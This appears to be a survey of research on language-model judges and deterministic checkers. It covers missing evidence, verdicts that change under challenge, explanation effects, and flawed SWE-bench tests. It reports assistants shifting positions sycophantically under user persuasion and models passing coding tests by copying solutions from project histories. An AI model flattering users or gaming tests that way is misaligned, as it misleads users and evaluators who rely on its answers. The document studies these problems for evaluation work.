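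On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors and the model judge given the source found 91.5%. The graph also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per faultless answer against 7.5. It did better on text generated from structured data, while the model judge did better on answers to questions. The graph combines many scores from the entailment model, which found only 64% of the errors when used on its own to compare sentences in pairs. The entailment model gave high scores even to claims that contained a marked error (median 0.986, against 0.995 for faultless claims).

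The graph failed when a correct answer paraphrased its source, because the entailment model tended to treat reworded claims as unsupported. On 200 pairs of HaluEval summaries, it flagged 96% of the faulty summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. On LLM-AggreFact, it scored 0.621, well below all three model judges that were given the document. An evaluator would need to test such a program on answers in the same style as those it will check. A program that inspects an application's stored records doesn't have to handle paraphrase, but it can only check facts that the application records.

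The graph did not work as an input for the model judge either. The judge raised 18.39 false alarms per faultless answer when it was given the graph as text instead of the source, more than five times as many as with the source (see the earlier table). Structured input can therefore make a judge worse even when it is derived from the right material. Numbering the source sentences and asking for citations, a much lighter kind of structure, slightly reduced false alarms.

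### When a system acts on uninformed verdicts

False alarms do more damage when a system revises its answers in response to them. If a judge that hasn't seen the travel policy flags a correct limit of 150 as too low, the assistant may change it to 180.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as limits on length. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, received a report from a judge, and revised them. The program then checked the revisions, so these results don't depend on a model to match complaints with errors. For comparison, the researchers also had the models revise without a report, or with a correct report from the program. They repeated the experiment with one of the models on HaluEval questions and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of requirements met on IFEval and the share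 of correct answers on the other two.

| Report used for one revision | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from a checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, reports from the uninformed judge led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements as unmet, and the models broke the other 146 while making other changes. On a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

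This was a severe test, because the uninformed judge saw only the response and not the instruction it was meant to follow. In a later run, the judge also saw the user's request, but without requirements such as format and length, as if those were in a separate set of instructions for the assistant. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points and ended 14 points below the result of simply asking for a revision. The HaluEval test was closer to ordinary use, since the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. The judge's reports did harm there too, but not clearly more than asking for a revision with no report.

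Giving Gemini the source material removed most of the harm but brought little benefit. Results on IFEval were about the same as with no report, and those on GSM8K were slightly worse than the original answers, though that difference could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results on all three datasets by 6 to 16 points when it had the source material, and made all three worse when it didn't. The Haiku test was exploratory, but two repeats gave the same pattern. Leaving out the source material therefore hurt more consistently than including it helped, and the benefit depended on the judge.

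### Does more material make judges agree?

Kumar's experiments measured accuracy, not agreement between judges. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Three examiners and three model judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) each received the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. Alpha, the measure of agreement, was 0.77 among the model judges and 0.36 among the examiners.

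The regulation and the reference answer leave a judge with less to decide. The regulation sets out how to turn the quality of an answer into a score from 0 to 10, and the reference answer gives the conclusion and the sections of law that support it. But with only 15 answers, both alphas are uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges and −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners.

The gap in alpha between judges and examiners came almost entirely from one of the three questions. On the other two, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. On the third, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section. The regulation gives a correct conclusion 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but has no rule for this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The judges gave them between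 5.5 and 7, although all of the judges had noticed the omission.

The material did not settle how to score these answers, yet the judges largely agreed. Similarly, in a wider panel of 26 judges, 22 gave the three answers 5 points or more on average, and none consistently scored as low as the strict examiner. High agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they have enough material, because they may all fill a gap in the same way. The judges' higher alpha also doesn't show that they graded better than the examiners, since nobody had established which reading of the regulation was right.

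A coding contest provides a firmer test, because running a program shows whether it works. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, collected 517 programs from 15 participants who could use AI tools. Four judges, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, estimated the probability that the contest would accept each program. They always saw the problem statement and the code. The researchers varied how much they saw of the participant's conversations with AI tools:

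| Conversation logs shown | Average length | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 characters | 0.371 |
| First part of all the logs | 12,000 characters | 0.418 |
| Parts about the same problem, where possible from before the submission | 6,821 characters | 0.435 |

Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, can measure agreement among more than two raters. To compute it, Amin and colleagues split each judge's estimates at their median, so chance agreement should be about one half. On that assumption, the rise from 0.371 to 0.435 means that two judges agreed on about 72% of programs instead of 69%. The 95% interval for the rise of 0.064 runs from 0.0005 to 0.134, which barely excludes zero. When judges saw the unselected logs, their agreement was not clearly different from their agreement with either of the other two inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting relevant logs is better than sending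 the first 12,000 characters, only that about 43% less text gave at least similar agreement.

The selected logs also made two of the judges more accurate. Accuracy here is the probability that a judge scores an accepted program above a rejected one. Compared with no logs, that probability rose by 0.076 for Claude and 0.067 for the OpenAI judge, with no clear change for Gemini or DeepSeek. Logs can't change whether a program is correct, but they may contain clues about its correctness, such as an explanation of the method.

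The problem statement mattered more. In an earlier run, the judges had received a problem identifier instead of the statement, along with 12,000 characters of logs. When the researchers replaced the identifier with the statement and selected the relevant logs, accuracy rose by 0.130 to 0.295. Three judges also improved, by 0.095 to 0.249, when they received the statement without any logs. DeepSeek had the largest of these gains, but its model may have changed between the runs. The three judges probably received less text than before, but that text described what the program had to do.

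### Whether judges use what they receive

The amount of material therefore seems to matter much less than how far it settles the question. Ten irrelevant documents beside the right source lowered the RAGTruth judge's recall by a few points, while a single short reference summary undid most of the benefit of a news article. But a judge can still ignore material that settles the question.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges were better at classifying users' requests as safe or unsafe when terms in the requests were explained. A short explanation raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average for 194 requests with slang or references to events that were probably too recent for the judges to know. On another set, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because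 most of the judges already knew the terms.

Explanations taken from other requests did little harm, whereas in the RAGTruth test a source from another item greatly increased false alarms. But the judges had different tasks. A judge can easily ignore an explanation of a word that doesn't appear in the request, but one checking an answer against a source has to rely on that source, and almost every claim will look unsupported if it is the wrong one.

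The judges made much less use of the safety policy itself. Their accuracy hardly changed when Alloula and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, which suggests they had already learned a similar one in training. The researchers then changed the policy, for example by making every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. When the researchers called the two categories "1" and "2" and left out any mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many, so they were able to apply more of the new rules than they had when asked to judge safety.

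Agreement between judges can mislead an evaluator who uses it to decide which material to supply. If several judges learned similar ideas of safety in training, they may agree about a request whether or not they have read the policy. Removing the policy would then seem harmless until the evaluator adopted one that differed from what the judges had learned. The same could happen with a hotel limit if a company's rules were unusual.

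An evaluator can check for both problems with pairs of items that need different verdicts, such as the answer 180 given to two employees, only one of whom is going to a capital city. She applies her selection method to both items. If the inputs it produces are identical, the method has removed something decisive, and no judge can tell the two apart. If the inputs differ, she can run the judge on both. If it gives the same verdict each time, it has the fact it needs but isn't using it, and selecting more evidence is unlikely to help.

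## Arguments in the input and reasoning in the output

Besides evidence, a judge may receive arguments, such as the travel assistant's assurance that its figure is right or an employee's objection to the judge's verdict. Many judges also write an argument, because the prompt asks them to explain their verdict. Either kind of argument could make verdicts less stable. An evaluator would address the first by cutting prose from the input and the second by changing the requested output.

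### Disputing a verdict

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta measured how often nine models changed their verdicts when someone challenged them. The tasks included deciding whether a response was safe, whether a statement was toxic and whether an AI had written a text. Each task had a version with two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and one with a five-point scale, where the researchers generally counted a verdict as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

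Repeating the input, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, changed about 6% of two-label verdicts and 3% of five-point ones. The researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns, always in favour of the opposite verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten.

| Challenge | Two labels: one turn | Two labels: ten turns | Five points: one turn | Five points: ten turns |
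|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", with no argument | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A counterargument credited to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Arguments credited to three reviewers who all disagreed | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| New arguments each turn from another model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

With two labels, asking the judge to reconsider changed more than twice as many verdicts as a rerun did, even though the request contained no argument. Some of the instability therefore comes from the challenge itself. Including a counterargument raised the share of changed verdicts by about five points, and crediting it to an expert added two more. The challenge from three reviewers had a much larger effect, but it combined more arguments with a false claim of consensus, so the experiment can't show which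 mattered.

On the five-point scale, "Are you sure?" changed fewer verdicts than a rerun did, perhaps because a challenged judge can see its earlier score.

How consistently a judge repeated its verdicts was a poor guide to how well it resisted pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.1% of its verdicts on identical reruns, the lowest rate of the nine judges, while Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 11.7%, the highest. But across six kinds of sustained pressure, including a mixture of the scripted challenges, Grok kept its original verdict 81% of the time on average and Opus only 51%.

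The nine models were most likely to change their verdicts under pressure on items where they had disagreed with each other before any challenge. This disagreement predicted changes better than instability on reruns did, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42 in magnitude. An evaluator could collect one verdict from each of several judges to find the items on which an argument is most likely to change a verdict.

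The paper's summary gives higher figures, saying that verdicts changed 25–71% of the time under scripted challenges and 62–91% against an adaptive persuader. The 25–71% range matches only the three-reviewer challenge with two labels. The 62–91% range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded, whereas the table averages over the three.

The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the three reviewers changed 16.3% of verdicts, compared with 29.0% on the borderline items. The adaptive persuaders still changed about 70%, again counting a verdict as changed if any of the three succeeded.

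### Whether the changes corrected mistakes

Five of the six datasets had labels for the right answer. The changes moved away from the label 56–63% of the time under the scripted challenges and 70% of the time under adaptive persuasion.

How to interpret this depends on how accurate the judges were to begin with. Suppose a judge gets 75 of 100 items right and a challenge changes 20 of its verdicts, 12 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls to 71%. But the judge changed 16% of its right verdicts and 32% of its wrong ones, so it was more likely to change a verdict that was wrong. Accuracy still fell because the judge started with three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

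The design makes such losses likely because the challenger opposed every verdict, right or wrong. A challenger that objected only after finding a mistake would do less damage.

In three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge, significantly more verdicts moved towards the label than away from it. Two of these involved five-point ratings of safety, where 61% of the changes after a counterargument were corrections, and 57% when an expert's name was attached. Only 3.4% and 3.9% of verdicts changed in these two cases, so accuracy can't have risen much. The researchers say that challenges lowered accuracy in all 57 other combinations, but the lack of a significant improvement doesn't establish a decline.

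### When an argument contains the evidence

Removing every argument from the input can also remove facts that a judge needs. Suppose the assistant explains that 180 is right because the employee is going to Paris, a capital city. If the input doesn't mention the destination anywhere else, cutting the explanation removes the destination too. An evaluator could instead cut only the assistant's assurances, keep the destination and compare it with the booking.

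*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) discusses the same tension in law. Legal decision-makers must be open to argument to give the parties a fair hearing, but they aren't exercising judgment if they always side with the better advocate. The study used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Model judges received a fixed summary of the facts and main legal arguments, along with submissions written by other models of varying skill.

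The facts and the law stay the same, so if the verdict changes systematically when the advocates change, their submissions must be the cause. The change isn't necessarily a mistake, because Suttle and Lillis chose cases with no accepted right answer.

The hotel question has a right answer, so an evaluator could adapt this design to test whether an argument helps. She would prepare correct and incorrect answers, each with and without a persuasive explanation. The percentages below are invented to show two possible results.

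| | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Explanation makes the judge more lenient | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Explanation supplies useful facts | 95% | 10% | 92.5% |

The evaluator could safely remove the explanation in the second row, but removing it in the third would lower accuracy by 12.5 points.

Whether a judge sees both sides together may also matter. *Jagged Judges* cites work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. When the Meta researchers showed judges two opposing arguments at once, swapping the order of the arguments changed about 5% of two-label verdicts, roughly as many as rerunning the judge did. This suggests that judges are steadier when they weigh two opposing arguments than when someone disputes a verdict they have already given,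 but the test doesn't show how they would have decided without any arguments.

Sometimes the argument is part of what the judge must assess. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user in five-turn conversations with 13 assistants about contested topics. A judge then read each conversation, classified the assistant's final position and quoted the text that supported its verdict.

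The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if its position followed whichever side the user took. The median sycophancy rate was 50% when the user pressed for an opinion and 79% when the user argued a case without asking for one. The judge needed the user's arguments to recognize a concession, so removing them from its input would have made the task impossible.

### Explaining before deciding

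If a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the reasoning might lead it to a different verdict on each run. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* with SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions with six answers each. Judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are much closer in quality.

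SAGE measures a judge's consistency by the share of pairs on which its preference changes when the answers swap places. It also counts the fewest verdicts, out of the 30 on each question, that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

These measures overlap heavily because every pair that fails the swap test requires at least one change to the ranking. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the swap test on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question (25.0%), and its verdicts needed an average of 4.08 changes. Contradictions across different pairs therefore added only about 0.33 changes per question.

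In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues prompted the judges for a detailed explanation followed by a verdict. They then repeated the experiment, prompting for the verdict alone. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs for six of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
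| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges were less consistent when they did not write an explanation first. On the hard set, seven were less consistent and six were more consistent. So writing an explanation first does not generally make judges less consistent, though it does seem to for some, such as DeepSeek-V3.

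The results don't consistently support Feng and colleagues' suggestion that weak judges need explanations on hard pairs while the strongest can do without them. Without explanations, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, improved considerably, Qwen3-4B hardly changed, and the larger Qwen3-30B became much less consistent. The test also couldn't remove all reasoning from a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation.

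Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair, which reduced the share of inconsistent pairs by 16.1%. Writing the reasoning in advance and reusing it may therefore work better than producing a new argument for each comparison.

Judges were usually less consistent when they read one another's arguments. In one test, copies of the same model took on roles such as critic and scientist and debated each pair. For Qwen3-4B, the debate raised the share of inconsistent pairs from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard one.

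On the hard set, Qwen3-30B did worse with debate than with an ordinary prompt that had it work alone and give an explanation. Its rate (lower is better) was 51.8% with debate and 41.3% with the ordinary prompt. Debate did improve on the same model judging without an explanation, which had a rate of 64.9%.

Panels of three different models that judged independently were slightly more consistent than their best member. The inconsistency rate fell from 25.0% to 24.5% on the hard set for a panel of strong models, and from 41.5% to 40.0% for a panel of weaker ones. The panels and the debates used different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reading arguments.

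### Explaining after deciding

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models judge whether programs met their written requirements, using more than 700 tasks that each had a correct program and a faulty one. In one prompt, they asked only for yes or no. In another, they asked for the verdict first and then an explanation, and in a third they also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how many of the correct programs each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks.

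| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation raised false alarms in eight of the 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, lowered them in six and left them unchanged in one. Asking for both an explanation and a fix produced more false alarms than the plain prompt in all 15.

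The longer prompts often helped judges catch faulty programs, though GPT-4o had little room to improve. It accepted 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs under the plain prompt and none under the longest, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

A language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that follows a verdict can't have influenced it. The request for an explanation must have changed the verdict. The longest prompt asks for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, which may bias the judge toward finding a fault. Asking for reasons in order to make verdicts easier to check may therefore change the verdicts.

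Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported the verdict. A judge contradicts itself if it answers "no" and then argues that the program is correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar error when it passed a response that should have failed according to the model's own explanation.

Checking whether a judge's verdict matches its explanation can catch contradictions, but not wrong explanations. When judges rejected correct programs, 48.2% of their explanations claimed an error in the program's logic, and 14.1% relied on a requirement the task never stated. These explanations support a verdict of "no", so the check would miss them.

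### What a fixed format guarantees

A fixed output format, like the one Ayyagari used to recover lost verdicts, solves a different problem. The software can enforce it by blocking any word that would break the format and rescaling the probabilities of the words that remain. If a judge would otherwise write "pass" with probability a and "fail" with probability b, then under a format that allows only those two verdicts, the probability of a pass is

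a / (a + b)

Suppose a judge that sees the answer of 180 without the employee's destination writes "pass" 45% of the time, "fail" 35% of the time, and "the destination is missing" the other 20%. If the format allows only "pass" or "fail", the judge passes the answer about 56% of the time and fails it 44%. Every verdict is now readable, but two runs would agree only 51% of the time, and the judge can no longer report that the destination is missing, which was the only useful reply.

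At temperature 0, nearly every run would return "pass", so the verdicts would agree as well, but the judge still wouldn't have the employee's destination.

The order of the output fields may also change the verdict, even though a program can read either order equally easily. One of the safety prompts in *Jagged Judges* asks for the verdict first and a brief explanation second, so the explanation can't inform the verdict unless the model has already reasoned privately. Reversing the fields would make the judge explain before deciding, as in SAGE's main experiment.

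An evaluator can keep the fixed format and still let the judge report a problem by adding a third verdict, "cannot tell", and a field for the missing fact. In the hotel case, she would learn from that field that she needs to supply the destination.

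## Deterministic checkers as a ceiling

A fixed format lets a program read a judge's verdict. For some criteria, a deterministic checker can compute the verdict without a judge.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the travel assistant writes that the nightly limit in Paris is €180. A checker first extracts a value, for example by taking the first number after the word "limit". It then normalises the value by removing the euro sign and turning the text "180" into a number. Next, it compares that number with a specification, which consists of the Paris limit in the company's records and a rule that the two figures must be equal, and returns a pass or a fail.

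Any of these steps can go wrong. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares claims in language models' answers with scientific databases, and reports several such failures. In one, extraction failed because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote molecular formulas with subscript characters that the program couldn't read. About half of the model's formulas were wrong, but the checker caught almost none of the errors.

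Normalisation failed in a test on physical constants. The checker dropped the exponent from values written like 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, and about 23 of the roughly 29 errors it reported were correct values it had misread. The bug also made the checker look more useful than it was. When a model received the "correction", it restated the same value in plainer characters, the checker read it properly, and accuracy seemed to rise from 84% to 99%. With a better parser, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after.

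The checker's specification used the wrong reference values for band gaps, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. The values came from a database of computed band gaps, which run 1 to 2 electronvolts below experimental ones. The models mostly gave experimental values, so 107 of the 116 band gaps that the checker flagged were correct.

If a checking program returns a fail when it crashes or finds nothing to compare, it may mark down a correct answer for its format. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark of agents that use websites, returns an error message instead of a score of zero when there is a crash or a malformed specification.

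### Two ceilings

A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same input in the same computing environment, so its perfect repeat-run agreement is the upper limit for a judge. The environment matters because it can change the result. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a set of coding problems checked by software tests, where differences in the operating system or Python version could make tests fail by chance.

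The ceiling on validity is usually lower, and it depends on the specification and what the program can read. If the company's records wrongly give 150 for Paris, the checker will mark every correct Paris answer wrong on every run. If the program never receives the employee's destination, it can't distinguish the two employees who both got the answer 180 any better than a judge can.

A judge can therefore be more accurate than a checker, even though it can't be more consistent. This is most likely when an answer is right in a way that whoever wrote the specification didn't foresee.

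### Application records and screenshots

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compared a checker with a model judge on 120 tasks that AI agents had attempted in desktop software. For each application, an AI agent had written a program that reads the application's files, settings or databases and reports its findings in named fields. The judge read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions during each attempt, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots. The checker and the judge used the same checklist for each task, and people labelled the same attempts.

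| Matched the human verdict | Checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole task | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| On each checklist item | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is 5 points on items but 15 on tasks, because a single wrong item can change a task's verdict. Tasks in the full benchmark average 6.9 checks. If mistakes were independent and each one changed the task's verdict, the judge would have matched people on about 57% of tasks and the checker on 83%. Both did better than that, so their mistakes probably clustered on a few tasks or fell on tasks the agent had failed anyway.

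The judge and the checker differ in the evidence they see as well as in how they assess it. Wei and colleagues describe an agent that types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, but the file shows the mistake. Some of the judge's 25 mismatches must have come from what it saw rather than how it judged. Giving the judge the same named fields that the checker reads would separate the two causes. Kumar and colleagues' judges became far more accurate when they received the source material, which suggests that providing these fields could close much of the gap.

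The checker also needed a lot of debugging. Its first version matched people on about 85% of the 120 tasks, only six points more than the judge. Wei and colleagues then had an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the checker's verdicts with those of a language-model evaluator. The two disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong in 76 of them. An automated procedure fixed the checker's errors in 68 of those, and its agreement with people on the original 120 tasks rose to 94%.

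More than half of the checker's final lead over the judge therefore came from repairing faults that a language model found. Like Han and Kim's search for disputed criteria, this method misses mistakes that both sides make. It could also introduce mistakes, because it revises the checker until the checker agrees with the model's verdict on the disputed criteria.

The result applies only to tasks that code can check reliably. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because code could not reliably check at least one criterion in each, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. A judge with a screenshot might do better than code on those tasks.

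### Hardening a checker for written answers

A checker that reads a spreadsheet cell avoids most of the difficulty of extracting an answer from text. TIMEWARP's checkers have to find the answer in an agent's written reply, which might give the number of soundbars under $150 as "2", "two" or "There are two".

Ishmam and Marino built their checkers from five functions, which look for an exact match, required text, forbidden text, a number or a list. Before comparing text, the checkers remove differences in accents, capitals, spacing and formatting. They read "thirteen" and "57.7 million" as numbers and compare whole words so that "10" doesn't match part of "100". Checkers grade 229 of the benchmark's 231 goals, and a model judge grades the two that call for a subjective comparison.

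To make the specifications more reliable, Ishmam and Marino had a language model draft each one along with three correct answers in different wordings and three wrong answers that were nearly correct. A second model then looked for answers that the specification would wrongly accept or reject. The final version had to accept the reference answer and all three correct examples, and reject the three near misses and the reference answers to other goals. The researchers reviewed the cases that the models flagged, and five of the reference answers turned out to need correcting.

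The hardened checkers agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of one agent's attempts, or all but one of 768. The judge had passed 98.57% of those attempts, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed almost as often. With only one disagreement, though, the checkers must have failed at least 10 of the 11 attempts that the judge failed. Still, 11 failures are too few to test a checker thoroughly.

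The attempts were also unusually easy to grade. The agent was producing examples for training other agents, so it received the desired answers in advance, along with plans for finding them, and its replies probably stayed close to the reference wording. An agent that had to find the answers itself might phrase them in ways the specifications don't cover.

In a separate test, the judge rejected a correct reply because it listed three order codes in a different sequence from the reference. The question left open whether the sequence mattered, and the judge treated it as required. A specification has to include such choices in advance, so a person can see them and correct them once for all future runs.

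### Databases and a judge's memory

Polat and colleagues compared their checker with a judge on claims about molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups (classes of crystal symmetry). The judge, a strong reasoning model without tools, had to rely on memory, while the checker could consult databases. The table gives recall (the share of wrong claims flagged) and precision (the share of flags that were justified).

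| Claim | Checker: recall | Checker: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Formation energy | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Space group | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Based on these figures, for every 100 wrong formulas, the checker would catch 92 and raise about 88 false alarms, while the judge would catch 71 and raise about 12. Even with the right database, then, the checker was worse than the judge at avoiding false alarms. The space-group results are much less certain because the models' answers contained only 16 wrong space groups.

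The checker did worst on formation energy, where it missed more than two-thirds of the errors. Polat and colleagues attribute this to difficulty extracting the values, but their grading program found a formation energy in 92% of the answers, so many of the misses probably came from a later step, such as linking a value to the right compound. The program found a space group in only 54% of answers. Either the model gave none or the program couldn't recognize it, and a checker can't test a claim it hasn't extracted, however good its database is.

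The checker has one advantage that recall and precision don't show, which is that it can supply the correct value. Polat and colleagues gave that value to the model whenever the checker flagged a claim, and asked it to answer again. They express the share of claims still wrong afterwards as

e₁ = e₀(1 − rp) + (1 − e₀)fb

Here e₀ is the share of claims that were initially wrong, r is the share of those that the checker flags, and p is the share of flagged errors that the model repairs. f is the share of correct claims that the checker flags by mistake, and b is the share of those that the model then makes wrong.

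At first, 22% of formulas were wrong. The checker flagged 82% of these errors in live use, and the model repaired 97% of those flagged. If false alarms do no harm, 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, should remain wrong. The measured figure was about 4%. For formation energy, the checker flagged only 19% of the errors in live use, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

False alarms did little harm to formulas. Correction fixed 86 answers and spoiled 6, counting each combination of question and model once. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reports from a judge without the source material led models to break far more requirements than they fixed. A false alarm probably does less harm when it comes with a correct value, because the model can check that its answer already matches.

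### When the tests are wrong

Software tests are the most familiar deterministic checkers. SWE-bench takes real problems from open-source projects and grades a model's solution with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other should pass before and after the change, to show that it hasn't broken anything else.

In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests, the problem description or both in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working solutions over implementation details.

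The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, and a broken test is one reason for failing. It amounts to about 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems outside the audit are more likely to include tests that accept wrong solutions, since such tests make a problem easier to pass.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, AI agents screened all 731 public tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each task the agents flagged. The agents may have missed some faults. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro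 is even worse*, describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had chosen, which a model could only guess or remember.

If 30% of the tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 70%, and would get the same score on every run.

A model can also pass tests without solving the problem itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The tests check only the finished code, so they can't detect copying.

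### Comparing an answer with a reference

Many questions have one right answer that people can write in several ways. A program that compares text will reject √2/2 if the reference is 1/√2, or 0.5 km if the reference is 500 m. Better programs convert units or use algebra to test whether two formulas are equal, but someone has to write rules for each kind of answer. A common alternative is to give a model the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and ask only whether the two answers match. This task is much narrower than judging quality, but the model still has to interpret the answers.

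Having the same value as the reference isn't always enough, either. If a question asks for a formula in its simplest form, an unsimplified version should fail even though it has the same value. If a reference lists several acceptable answers, the question may require only one or all of them. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 30 such patterns and used them in training small models to compare answers.

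The CompassVerifier paper describes a hard test drawn from over 1.3 million answers by more than 50 models. The researchers discarded answers on which three Qwen2.5 models gave the same verdict, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. People labelled the rest, and further filtering left 2,817 answers. The test was selected for difficulty, so accuracy on it is lower than in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 was right on 81.1% of the answers and the largest CompassVerifier model on 90.8%.

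The table shows F1 scores for correct answers, out of 100.

| Type of answer | GPT-4.1 | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| Several sub-questions | 44.7 | 89.2 |
| Sequence | 43.3 | 74.6 |
| Number | 31.6 | 74.7 |
| Formula | 22.9 | 71.4 |
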